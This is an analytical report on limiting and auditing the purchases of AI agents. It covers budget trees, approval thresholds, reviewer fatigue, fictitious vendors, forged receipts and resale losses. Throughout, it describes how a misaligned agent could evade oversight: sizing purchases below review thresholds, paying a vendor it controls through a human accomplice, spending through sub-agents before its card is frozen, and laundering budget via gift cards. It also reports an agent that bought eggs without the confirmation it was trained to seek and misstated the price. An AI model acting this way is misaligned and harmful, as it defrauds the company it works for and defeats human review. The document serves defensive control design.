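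For most companies, the strongest backstop is a separate balance for agents' cards. If the agents normally spend $3,000 a month, the company could add $750 a week and turn off automatic top-ups. A rogue agent could then spend about $750 before someone had to add more money, though late or forced charges could still push the balance below zero. The company must also keep the agent from moving money into that balance. If the cards use credit, a small separate credit line limits spending in the same way. An agent's key shouldn't include Stripe's separate permission for changing credit policies.

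A company on Stripe could also limit an agent's spending by setting a $1,000 monthly limit on a cardholder and letting the agent create cards but not update cardholders. Spending on every new card for that cardholder would then count toward the same $1,000. But Stripe's permissions cover types of action and don't appear to restrict an API key to one cardholder. If the agent can create cards for other cardholders, the total it can spend depends on the limits for all of them. A separate account for agents avoids this problem.

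### When one agent gives budgets to others

An agent may divide a task among other agents and give each one a budget. Here a purchasing agent has $1,000 for the month, and the research agent under it has hired two helpers:

- Purchasing agent: $1,000
  - Research agent: $500
    - First helper: $300
    - Second helper: $300
  - Design agent: $400

The helpers' budgets add up to $600, but the research agent has only $500. Whether this matters depends on which limits each charge counts toward.

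| What the system checks | Most that all five agents can spend |
|---|---|
| Only the limit of the agent that is buying | $2,500 |
| That agent's limit and the limit of the agent directly above it | $1,500 |
| That agent's limit and the limit of every agent above it | $1,000 |
| Money set aside in advance, so no agent can give away more than it has left | $1,000 |

In the first case, all five agents can spend their full budgets. In the second, the helpers' spending counts toward the research agent's $500 but not toward the purchasing agent's total, so the helpers can spend $500 while the purchasing and design agents spend another $1,000 between them. In the third, the helpers' purchases count toward every budget above them, so the smaller budgets don't have to add up to the parent's. If each helper tries to spend $300, the system declines any purchase that would take their combined spending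 over $500.

Setting money aside in advance also caps the total at $1,000, but it is less flexible. After setting aside $300 for the first helper, the research agent could give the second only $200. If the first helper then needed just $50, the other $250 would sit unused until the research agent took it back. Counting each purchase toward every budget above it avoids this, but requires an accurate running total, which signed tokens alone can't provide.

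Card platforms such as Stripe and Lithic can enforce only part of this tree because they count spending at two levels. On Stripe, a company could give all five agents cards under one cardholder with a $1,000 limit and set a separate limit on each card. Stripe would enforce the $1,000 limit and each agent's own limit, but not the $500 limit shared by the research agent and its helpers. The company would have to track that shared limit in its own software or give the group a separate balance.

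The other restrictions also have to pass down the tree. If the purchasing agent can buy only from two software vendors, it shouldn't be able to give a helper a card that works anywhere. A helper's card should expire no later than its parent's authority, and freezing the parent should freeze every card below it. Otherwise, an agent that expects to lose its card could keep spending through a helper. Most helpers don't need the authority to create cards, and withholding it keeps the tree small enough for a person to check.

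## Which purchases do humans approve, and why do the thresholds rise?

Many companies set an approval threshold for an agent's purchases. Purchases up to that amount go through automatically, and larger ones wait for a person. An agent that can't raise its own limits may still gain freedom to spend over time, because the people who supervise it get tired of approving its purchases.

### Where products set the threshold

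Consumer products tend to set the threshold at zero, requiring approval for every purchase. In the Link wallet, each request from an agent covers one seller and one amount, and Stripe releases a one-time payment credential only after the customer approves. According to Stripe, Meta's personal agent, Muse, makes purchases through the same wallet, and consumers approve the total of each one.

Business products leave more of the choice to the customer. Fireblocks lets a company require a person's approval above an amount it chooses, and sends each approval request to a mobile app. Ramp recommends different rules for different actions, such as a dollar threshold for ordinary procurement and a separate rule for the first payment to a new vendor. The separate rule makes sense because a $30 payment to an unknown vendor can deserve more attention than a $300 renewal.

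### 1,000 purchases at three thresholds

Suppose an agent spends its monthly budget of $100,000 on 1,000 purchases: 500 at $10, 300 at $50, 150 at $200 and 50 at $1,000. Each review takes three minutes. The last column of the table shows how much a misaligned agent could spend without review if it also made 1,000 purchases but sized them to avoid review.

| Threshold | Purchases to review | Reviewers' time | Value left unreviewed | Most a misaligned agent could spend unreviewed |
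|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 500 | 25 hours | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| $100 | 200 | 10 hours | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| $500 | 50 | 2.5 hours | $50,000 | $100,000 |

If the agent is honest, raising the threshold from $25 to $100 is worthwhile. It saves 15 hours and leaves another $15,000 unreviewed, or $1,000 for each hour saved. Going from $100 to $500 leaves another $4,000 unreviewed for each hour saved. If the agent is misaligned, the first increase already exposes the whole budget, so the second adds no further exposure.

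The company could fix most of this by keeping the $100 threshold but capping automatic approvals at $20,000 a month, after which a person would have to approve every purchase. In the example, the honest agent's purchases would just fit under the cap. A misaligned agent could divert $20,000 without review instead of $100,000, even if it split larger orders to stay under the threshold.

### Three thresholds over time

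The US federal micropurchase threshold has the longest record. Employees need competing quotes for purchases above it. It is not an approval limit, but purchases above it also face more checks. The thresholds in the table come from the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. They are compared with the original $2,500, adjusted by the US consumer price index and rounded to the nearest $100.

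| Year | Threshold | $2,500 of 1994 in that year's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2006 | $3,000 | $3,400 |
| 2015 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| 2020 | $10,000 | $4,300 |
| 2025 | $15,000 | $5,400 |

Until 2015 the threshold rose more slowly than prices, so by then it had fallen by about an eighth in real terms. Most of the increase since then came in 2020, when a rule implemented a rise that Congress had legislated, and the rest came in 2025. The law requires an inflation adjustment every five years, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025), and the government classed the 2025 increase as one. But the threshold rose 50% in 2025, while prices had risen only about 25% since the 2020 rule. Rounding probably explains part of the difference. The threshold is now almost three times what it would be if it had kept pace with inflation since 1994.

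Britain's limit on contactless card payments, above which the shopper has to enter a PIN, rose faster. It went from £10 in 2007 to £45 in 2020, during the pandemic, and £100 in 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *UK contactless card payment limits could be unlimited* (2025). British consumer prices rose by roughly 40% over those 14 years, so a limit that kept pace with them would have reached only about £14. The average contactless payment in 2024 was £15.86.

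The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payments, then removed the national cap from March 2026 for providers with strong fraud controls. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* mentions inflation among the reasons. But White (2026), in *Banks and payment firms can now scrap the £100 contactless limit*, asked providers about their plans, and most did not intend to raise their limits when the change took effect. These firms had a reason to hesitate, since they must reimburse customers for unauthorized fraud.

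Data on coding agents show a loosening of approval that inflation cannot explain. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve its actions one by one unless they changed the settings. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Some of the difference may arise because users who distrust an agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

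Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. Someone watching an agent write code can often stop it halfway and undo the work. A card purchase takes seconds, so watching the agent is a weaker substitute for approving the purchase first.

By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team plans, so a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) now reviews most of the actions users used to approve.

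Thresholds rise partly because people notice the work of approving purchases right away but may never discover a bad purchase that gets through. After six months without a reported problem, a $100 threshold looks too cautious, even if the agent has been diverting money in $90 purchases that nobody checked.

### How carefully people review

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the August article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most were probably harmless. To test whether people are still reading, someone has to insert a request that a careful reader would refuse.

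Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits what the industry calls approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, another maker of coding agents, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

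People may do better with purchases than the 13.6% suggests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so approving a bad command did them no harm, and an approval screen that shows a price is easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is a good reason not to send one employee 500 approval requests a month.

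Even weak review can catch an agent that diverts money repeatedly. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of bad purchases, and catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad purchases is 77%. For a tired reviewer who catches 5%, it is 40%. One catch may be enough if the company then freezes the card and checks everything else. At the same rates, the two reviewers would miss a single large diversion 86% and 95% of the time.

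The classifier's results only partly support the earlier warning that a second AI agent is a poor substitute for a human approver. The classifier did better than people who were clicking through requests, but it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A diverted purchase would pose a similar problem, because the charge is ordinary except that the user didn't want it. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch mistakes and overeager behavior, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would catch a misaligned agent, whose faults the reviewing model may share.

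Ramp reports that its AI agents for reviewing expenses enforce spending policy with 99% accuracy and pass 10% to 15% of expenses to people. If only 1% of expenses break the policy, a program that approved everything would also be 99% accurate. The share of policy-breaking expenses that the agents catch would be more useful to a buyer.

Two details of Anthropic's work suggest ways to improve human review. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A company could show reviewers the vendor's own list of items before they read the agent's memo, although this wouldn't help against a false invoice, which the next section covers. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a person who approves one purchasing plan a week will probably read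 it more closely than 50 separate requests.

To keep reviewers' workload manageable, a company should also limit the number of approvals each reviewer handles per day. GAO's *Purchase Cards* cites an audit standard of no more than seven cardholders for each approving official, but a company shouldn't apply that ratio to agents, since one agent could make more purchases than seven employees.

### The agent that bought eggs

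Approval also fails if the agent doesn't ask for it. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it in to grocery sites that held saved credit cards. Operator bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from a card alert.

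OpenAI had trained Operator to seek confirmation before purchases and other actions that are hard to undo, so it should have asked first. OpenAI acknowledged the error and said it was adding stricter requirements. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that in a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases that required confirmation. At that rate, an agent making 200 purchases would skip about 16 confirmations. Newer agents may ask more reliably, but asking was a trained behavior, and a misaligned agent could stop doing it. Under Stripe's arrangement, the agent has no payment credential until the customer approves, so it can't pay through Link without approval. It could still use a card that the shop had already saved.

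Operator also reported the wrong price, $19.68. A system with a $25 threshold would have approved the purchase automatically if it relied on the agent's figure, but would have stopped it if it used the amount in the merchant's authorization request.

### The cost of a $1 limit

In February 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's card program, cut the limit on its own employees' cards to $1 and asked 15 other agencies to reduce theirs. GSA (2025) called the $1 limit "a commonly used risk mitigation best practice" and said it had a process for approving essential purchases. An executive order then froze most federal employees' cards for 30 days, with exceptions. By late March, agencies had deactivated or cut to $1 about 299,000 cards, most of them travel cards, according to figures from the Department of Government Efficiency in The Washington Times (2025).

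The $1 card limit soon disrupted work. Natanson, Davies and Lamothe (2025) reported in *DOGE’s $1 spending card limit touches everything* that food safety scientists were running out of cleaning fluid for their laboratories. Contractors who help identify soldiers killed in combat had to pause their work. Fortune (2025) quoted an employee who was asking other offices for spare supplies.

The savings are hard to see in the yearly totals. GSA's *Statistics and Reports* puts total card spending at $39.7 billion for fiscal year 2024, and GSA puts it at $39.4 billion for 2025, a fall of less than 1%. The average transaction grew from $441 to $480, which implies about 9% fewer transactions. These totals cover purchase, travel and fuel cards, and nearly five months of the 2025 fiscal year came before the freeze, so they can't isolate the freeze's effect. They are consistent with agencies making fewer,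 larger purchases rather than buying much less.

Tight limits can also weaken other checks. GSA's inspector general said it left travel cards out of its fiscal year 2026 audit plan partly because of the $1 limits and partly because it already rated the risk low. A company that requires approval for every purchase might similarly stop auditing its agents and rely entirely on people who approve 97% of the time.

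### Checking a sample after purchase

Purchase cards came into use largely because approving purchases in advance was expensive. PaymentsJournal's *Paperwork Over Plastic* cites a GAO estimate that paying by card, with review afterward, saves the government about $70 in administrative costs per transaction. The Department of the Interior gave its cardholders blanket authority for most micropurchases. When GAO recommended documented approval in advance, Interior replied that this would cost more than it saved. As a compromise, GAO suggested "broad, but not unlimited, preauthorizations", which are similar to an agent budget.

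In the example of 1,000 purchases, ten hours of work is enough for 200 reviews. With a $100 threshold, all 200 go to the larger purchases, and an agent that keeps each diversion under $100 avoids review. The company could instead require approval only above $500, which takes 50 reviews, and use the other 150 to check a random sample of the remaining 950 purchases. If 20 of the 950 were bad, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the bad purchases in the sample, the chance of catching one is still about 80%.

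Review after purchase also lets the reviewer wait for the vendor's invoice, compare purchases with each other and spend ten minutes on a strange one without holding up the agent's work. No published experiment appears to compare the two methods for agents' purchases, so the claim that sampling catches more per hour is based on arithmetic and the evidence of fatigue.

Sampling catches a bad purchase only after the money is spent. It suits small, repeated purchases, where catching one can prevent later ones. A company should still require advance approval for any purchase it couldn't afford to lose even once, and it should sample often. With weekly samples, a misaligned agent might have only a week of automatic spending before someone reviews some of its purchases.

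### When to raise a threshold

Suppose the company wants to raise its threshold from $100 to $500 without adding a sample. This would save 7.5 hours a month, worth $450 if a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, and leave another $30,000 of monthly spending unreviewed. The change breaks even if 1.5% of that money goes to waste or diversion. If the company has checked 200 random purchases between $100 and $500 and found nothing wrong, the true share of bad purchases is probably below about 1.5%, which is barely enough to justify the increase.

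That calculation assumes the reviewers would have noticed a bad purchase. If they catch only half, the company needs about 400 clean reviews, and at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, nearly 1,500. The company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by slipping fake bad purchases into the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. A high approval rate or a lack of complaints is not a good substitute for this test.

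Even a well-measured record shows only how the agent behaved under the old threshold. A misaligned agent could buy carefully until the threshold rises, so the company must also consider whether it could bear losing everything the agent can spend between reviews. The FCA considered both average and worst-case losses before it removed the contactless cap. *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (FCA, 2025) reports that fraud cost only about 1.3p per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for all unauthorized fraud. Payment Expert (2025) reports that the FCA also modeled a deliberately pessimistic case with a £150 limit, in which fraud rose by up to £31.3 million a year, or 131%.

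An increase that only matches inflation needs no such evidence. If vendors raise their prices by 5%, moving the threshold from $100 to $105 doesn't let the agent buy more without approval. For larger increases, the company can set an expiry date, so the old threshold returns unless someone renews the new one with fresh evidence. The old threshold should also return when the agent switches to a new AI model, because the clean record comes from the previous model's purchases.

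## Could an agent pay a vendor that it controls?

A reviewer who gets the invoice directly from the vendor can catch an agent that mislabels its purchases, unless the agent also controls the vendor. Companies have long had this problem with employees who set up their own vendor and approve its bills. The payment fits the budget and the invoice matches the charge, but the company receives nothing, or something worth much less than it paid.

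### Billing fraud by employees

In a billing scheme, an employee gets the employer to pay a false or improper bill. Three forms are relevant to an agent with a card:

- A fictitious vendor is a company that exists mainly on paper. The employee creates it and bills the employer for work that nobody did.
- An inflated invoice comes from a real vendor that cooperates with the employee. The vendor might charge $500 for $300 of work and share the extra $200.
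- A personal purchase is something the employee wanted, such as a television recorded as office equipment.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes figures on these schemes every two years. Billing schemes appeared in 508 of the 2,402 cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), or 21%. The median loss was $90,000 and the median duration was 14 months, or about $6,400 a month. The figures in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) were similar, at 22% of cases and a median loss of $100,000.

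The billing figures leave out many deals with accomplices, because ACFE counts kickbacks from a real vendor as corruption. When the main culprit worked in purchasing, 83% of cases involved corruption and 30% involved billing schemes. Dishonest purchasing staff therefore seem to collude with outsiders more often than they invent vendors.

These figures cover only detected cases that examiners chose to report, so they can't show how common billing fraud is. They also probably overstate the usual loss, because ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had finished investigating between January 2024 and September 2025.

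An agent with a $1,000 monthly budget could divert at most $14,000 in 14 months, if its limits held. Three quarters of the billing cases had larger losses, with the 25th percentile at $20,000. But ten agents with the same fault and separate budgets could together divert $140,000.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, which covers other schemes as well as billing. Internal audits found 15%, management reviews 13% and automated monitoring only 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Among the culprits, 39% lived beyond their means and 17% were unusually close to a vendor or customer, which can attract attention. An agent has no lifestyle for colleagues to notice, and it may complete the whole purchase without involving them. A company that relies on tips to catch dishonest employees would need more routine checks for its agents.

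### Could an agent become a merchant?

A misaligned agent may have little need for its own vendor if its card works for cloud services, since it could buy computing time for an account it opened. Auditors would class this as a personal purchase, and it requires no accomplice or merchant account. A vendor the agent controls would be useful mainly for turning the card budget into money it could save, or spend where the card doesn't work.

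An AI agent would need a person to act as the vendor's owner, because it can't own a company or open a bank account in its own name. That person would probably want a share of the money, and could keep all of it or report the agent. If the payment processor takes 3% of a $1,000 charge and the person keeps 30% of the rest, the agent gets $679.

In ACFE's sample of fraud by employees, 49% of cases involved at least two culprits. The median loss was $240,000 when a vendor took part and $55,000 when the culprit acted alone. Those employees could meet their partners through work, whereas an agent might have to persuade a stranger, and the figures don't measure how difficult that would be.

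The vendor would also need a merchant account, so it would have to pass an acquirer's or payment facilitator's checks. The Allied Wallet and Philippine casino cases show that these checks can fail, but people ran those schemes, so neither case shows that an AI agent could get an account on its own.

At the start of 2026, forged identity documents seemed a poor way to get past the checks. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models could imitate the look of an identity document but failed to reproduce its structure and forensic details. Image models have improved since then, so this result may no longer hold. An accomplice with genuine documents could also pass the checks without a forgery.

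Offering a plausible service is much easier. An agent can write a website, a price list and an invoice. It could also have its vendor deliver a real product, such as a market report that the agent wrote in a few minutes. The company would then pay $400 for work that its own agent could have done for almost nothing, and the agent would not have forged any documents.

The main obstacle in late 2026 is probably the need for a human owner who can pass identity checks. This judgment is based on how merchants get accounts, not on a test. The requirement adds cost and delay, but a company shouldn't treat it as a hard limit.

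A dishonest employee can set up a company from home, but an agent usually works on systems that its company or AI provider can monitor. Activity logs could show the agent writing to an accomplice or building the vendor's website. Someone has to read the logs, though, and they won't cover work that the agent has moved to other systems.

### Forged receipts

An agent that buys from a real vendor for its own purposes only has to hide what it bought. It could file a false receipt, but the issuer already has a record of the merchant, date and amount. The agent could claim that $300 of computing time for its own account was for company work, but unlike an employee who claims back cash expenses, it couldn't invent a $300 purchase.

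Most of the recent figures on AI-generated receipts concern employees' expense claims and come from companies that sell software to check those claims. AppZen, one of these companies, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025. In September 2025, AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the flagged fakes, according to ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants. By mid-May 2026, the share had reached 70.8%.

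The fake receipts were for small amounts. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that AppZen found 1,471 AI-generated fakes from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total. That is about $100 per receipt and $200 per employee. Fakes made from templates averaged just over $180. AppZen's co-founder told Treasury News Network that fakes of all kinds remain an extremely small share of receipts, and that employees choose amounts for the AI-generated ones that will pass automatic approval.

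A survey for Emburse, which also sells expense software, suggests the practice is much more common. Of 2,000 business professionals in the United States and Britain, 34% admitted using AI to make a fake receipt, according to TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts*. Some had only recreated a lost receipt for a real purchase. The survey and AppZen's data are hard to reconcile unless the software misses most fakes, the survey overstates the practice, or most people who do it do so very rarely. Both companies benefit if customers worry about fake receipts.

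ICAEW also reported that Ramp's software had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. This shows the software catches some fraud, but a buyer can't tell how well it works without knowing how many false alarms it raised and how many fakes it missed.

People are poor at judging receipts by eye. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 136 people without forensic training judged photographs of the kind used in consumer disputes. They missed 29.1% of the AI-generated receipts and lists and rejected 51.3% of the real ones. If ten receipts in 1,000 were fake, a reviewer with those error rates would flag about seven fakes and 508 real receipts. Four AI models accepted every real image in the whole set, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the image generator whose fakes were hardest to detect.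 The models date from about a year ago, so newer ones may do better.

Experience may not help reviewers much if an altered document looks right. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan reviewers packages of financial documents in which AI agents had changed the applicant's identity. The reviewers knew they were taking part in research but not that the files were altered. They raised a valid concern about 14 of 132 documents, or 10.6%. Every valid concern came from identifiers that didn't match, such as two different account numbers on one statement, and none came from a document's appearance.

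The study, by the fraud-detection company Scam.ai, had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison. Its most useful result is probably that reviewers noticed 9 of 23 mismatches within a single file (39%) but only 5 of 78 that required comparing files (6%). Ordinary software can compare account numbers across hundreds of files without having to judge whether an image is real.

Detectors that do judge the image have mixed results. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on AI-generated documents, including receipts and invoices. The best averaged 70.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own detector, trained on documents, reached 85.3%, but it scored exactly 50% on digital documents edited by one widely used image model. This is a serious weakness for checking agents' purchases, because online vendors usually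 send digital invoices rather than photographs of paper.

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a detector with 95.77% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's image generator. That test covered images in general, so accuracy on receipts could be lower.

Collecting receipts directly from vendors avoids most of this uncertainty. But neither that nor an image detector helps when the agent controls the vendor, because the invoice really does come from the vendor.

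### When the agent orders the service and confirms delivery

Suppose an employee orders a $400 office chair. Purchasing staff have already checked that the vendor exists. A warehouse worker signs for the chair when it arrives. Before paying, the accounts department compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check accountants call a three-way match. If the vendor is fictitious, no chair arrives and the match fails.

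If an agent instead orders a $400 market report, it may write the order, confirm that the report arrived and file the invoice. The three records will match even if the report is worthless. The table shows how the main controls change.

| Control | Chair handled by several employees | Report handled by one agent | Stronger check for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor vetting | Purchasing staff check the vendor | The agent chooses and describes the vendor | A person approves each new vendor |
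| Three-way match | A warehouse worker confirms delivery | The agent confirms delivery | The employee who needs the report confirms that it is useful |
| Separate buyer and approver | Two employees would have to conspire | A second agent may have the same fault | A person approves the purchase |
| Ownership check | Staff compare the vendor's address and bank account with employees' details | The owner may have no visible link to the company | Staff compare the vendor's website, email and phone number with accounts the agent has used |

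Many card purchases skip the three-way match, because companies use cards partly to avoid that paperwork. In its 2008 audit of government purchase cards, GAO found that independent confirmation of delivery was sometimes missing even when the rules required it.

Automating the match doesn't fix the problem if the software relies on the purchasing agent's records. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of agents' mistakes, gives an illustrative example of an agent that processes a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent finds an approved order for the same amount and declares the three-way match satisfied, without mentioning a delivery record. Because its written procedure is out of date, it also overlooks a flag in the vendor's file that calls for a purchasing department review. The agent in this example is honest, but a misaligned one could get the same invoice past this check without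 forging anything.

Delivery records can also be created after the invoice. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that matches invoices with orders, and another that can look for a missing delivery record or prompt its creation. The second agent saves time when a warehouse worker has forgotten to enter a delivery. To keep the match meaningful, the company should accept the new record only from someone who received the goods or used the service.

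*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separating the buyer from the approver amounts to self-approval when agents can approve one another's requests. A person should therefore approve new vendors, even if agents handle routine orders.

Ownership checks work best against careless fraud. An employee may set up a fictitious vendor with their own home address or a relative's bank account, but an agent has neither, so the checks have no such details to match. A new company with one owner and no other customers deserves a closer look, though many honest freelancers also fit that description. The card issuer could help by checking whether any of its other cardholders have paid the same merchant.

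A person may also have to judge whether the service was worth its price. In the market report example, the vendor exists and the report arrived, so every formal check can pass. An employee who knows the subject could compare the price with what such a report should cost and spot the problem in a few minutes. Reviewing every purchase this way would be too slow, but a company could review a random sample of digital services from newer vendors.

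ACFE's figures give some support for unannounced checks. At organizations that used surprise audits, the median fraud lasted 8 months, compared with 16 months at those that didn't, and the median loss was half as large. Organizations that use surprise audits may also be better run in other ways, so the audits probably don't explain the whole difference.

If the company paid a fictitious vendor by card and received nothing, it can dispute the charges as undelivered goods and may recover its money. However, card networks set deadlines for disputes, and a scheme that lasts 14 months could outlast them.

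A company can also limit the loss before it knows which vendors are honest. Suppose it splits a $1,000 monthly budget between two cards, one with an $850 limit that works only at vendors a person has vetted, and one with a $150 limit that works elsewhere. If the vetting is sound, a vendor that the agent controls could collect at most $150 a month within the limits, or $2,100 over 14 months instead of $14,000. The agent would need approval to spend more than $150 a month at unvetted vendors, which would delay some honest purchases.

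A vendor that the agent controls could still use force posts to get around the $150 limit, so a person should immediately check any that appear on the second card.

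## How much value survives conversion through gift cards and resale?

An agent that doesn't control a vendor can spend only at real merchants, and the goods it can buy there may be no use to it. A budget that works only at office supply stores is less fungible than cash, because an agent that wants something else has to buy supplies and resell them, usually for less than they cost.

If an agent spends *S* dollars and loses a share *d* of the value in conversion, it obtains *V* = *S* × (1 − *d*). The company loses the full *S* regardless of *d*, so a high conversion loss protects it only by making diversion less rewarding. To get $1,000 in cash at a 35% loss, an agent would have to divert about $1,540, which gives a reviewer more charges to notice.

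### What gift cards sell for

Gift cards have a legal resale market with visible prices. Offenberg (2007), in *Gift Cards*, collected data on 2,002 completed eBay sales of cards from 31 American chains between February and June 2004. On average, sellers received about 15% less than the balance on the card. Selling costs took roughly another 5%, so $1,000 of gift cards brought in about $800.

The loss depends on the shop. In Offenberg's data, it was smallest for home improvement and discount stores and largest for jewelry and clothing. Macmillan's economics textbook case *The Perfect Gift* describes a resale site that paid 90% of face value for Whole Foods cards but only 70% for Gap cards. McKenzie's *The secondary market in gift cards* explains part of the pattern by noting that builders buy materials at Home Depot anyway, so they will pay close to face value for its cards ($940 for $1,000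 in McKenzie's illustration). Resale firms pay the original holder less than they charge the buyer, so the holder would lose more than 6%.

Stores that sell the widest range of goods are useful to an honest agent, but their gift cards also hold their value best. A company that restricted its agent to specialist shops would increase the share of value lost in conversion but rule out more ordinary purchases.

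Offenberg's prices are more than 20 years old and come from people selling occasional unwanted presents, when eBay let each seller offer only one gift card a week. Today many sellers deal instead with resale firms, which investigate their suppliers closely because a seller who keeps the card number could spend the balance after being paid. McKenzie gives the example of a teacher who proves her job with a selfie and a pay stub. An AI agent would need a person to pass such a check for it, as it would to open a merchant account. If that person kept 30% of the $800, the agent would have $560 left.

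### Food benefits exchanged for cash

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, gives low-income American households a monthly balance that they can spend only on eligible food at authorized stores. This balance resembles an agent's budget with a strict category lock. Exchanging the benefits for cash, which officials call trafficking, is illegal. Households that do it usually sell their benefits to a food store at a discount.

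There is little evidence on the size of the resale discount. Whitmore (2002), in *What Are Food Stamps Worth?*, reported survey evidence that food stamps sold for about 65% of face value. TDCAA's *SNAP fraud*, an article from the Texas prosecutors' association, says that stores typically pay half the amount they charge to the benefit card. GAO's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018) also uses $50 for $100 of benefits, but only as an illustration. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general told Congress that people sell their cards "sometimes for pennies on the dollar", but gave no average (Walk (2026), in *Statement by The Honorable John Walk*).

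| What the holder sells | Evidence | Conversion loss | Cash from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards | Offenberg: eBay sales in 2004, including selling costs | 20% | $800 |
| Food stamps | Whitmore: survey evidence published in 2002 | 35% | $650 |
| SNAP benefits | TDCAA: prosecutors' typical figure | 50% | $500 |

Legal risk probably explains part of the difference. Anyone may buy a gift card, but a store that buys SNAP benefits can lose its place in the program and face prosecution, so it wants a larger cut. An agent selling to people who don't know where the goods came from might lose closer to 20%, but a 50% loss may be more realistic if the buyer has to knowingly take part in the scheme.

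USDA has better figures on the amount of benefits that people traffic. Wilson (2021), in *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, estimated that trafficking diverted $1.27 billion a year from 2015 to 2017, or 2.0% of benefits. Under a narrower definition, which counts a disqualified store only if the stated reason was trafficking, the estimate is $1.02 billion, or 1.6%. This was still the latest estimate in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025).

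Wilson started with stores that investigators or transaction data had flagged as suspicious, then reweighted the results to represent all authorized stores by size, ownership, location and sales. The calculation also assumes that 90% of benefits spent at a small trafficking store, and 40% at a large one, were trafficked. GAO traced these percentages to conversations with investigators in the 1990s and found that USDA had never tested them. If the share at small stores were 50%, the $1.02 billion estimate would fall to about $570 million. Other assumptions could raise the estimate. For 2012 to 2014, USDA reported about $1 billion a year, but GAO found that the appendices to that report supported estimates from $960 million to $4.7 billion.

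Small stores took about 15% of SNAP spending but accounted for at least 95% of estimated trafficking. By the narrower definition, about 10% of benefits spent at small stores were trafficked, compared with 0.01% at supermarkets and large groceries. Trafficking is harder to detect in a large store, so the true gap may be smaller. But a gap is plausible, because an owner at the till can agree to a private deal more easily than a cashier at a chain can. For an agent's card, this suggests that small, unvetted merchants deserve more attention than large chains, even though the chains sell more easily resold goods.

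The estimates also show that a heavy discount doesn't stop everyone. Some households gave up a third or half of their benefits because they needed cash for something else. A misaligned agent might accept an even worse rate, since it would be spending the company's money.

### What the scam figures measure

Criminals already move large sums through gift cards. In 2024 the FTC received more than 41,000 reports of scams involving gift and prepaid cards, with losses of $212 million, or about $5,000 per report, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by the security company Total Defense. FTC (2020) counted nearly $245 million in gift card payments to scammers over almost three years. 1440 WROK, an Illinois radio station, reports $199 million through the third quarter, apparently of 2025, but the figure is less certain because the same article gives the 2024 total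 as the total for 2025.

Gift cards are a small part of reported fraud. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025, with the largest losses through bank payments and cryptocurrency, according to *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (The Spokesman-Review). Phone and gift card scams were still among the top concerns of loss prevention specialists at more than 60 large retailers, according to *NRF finds shoplifting stabilizing as online fraud grows* (Howland, 2026).

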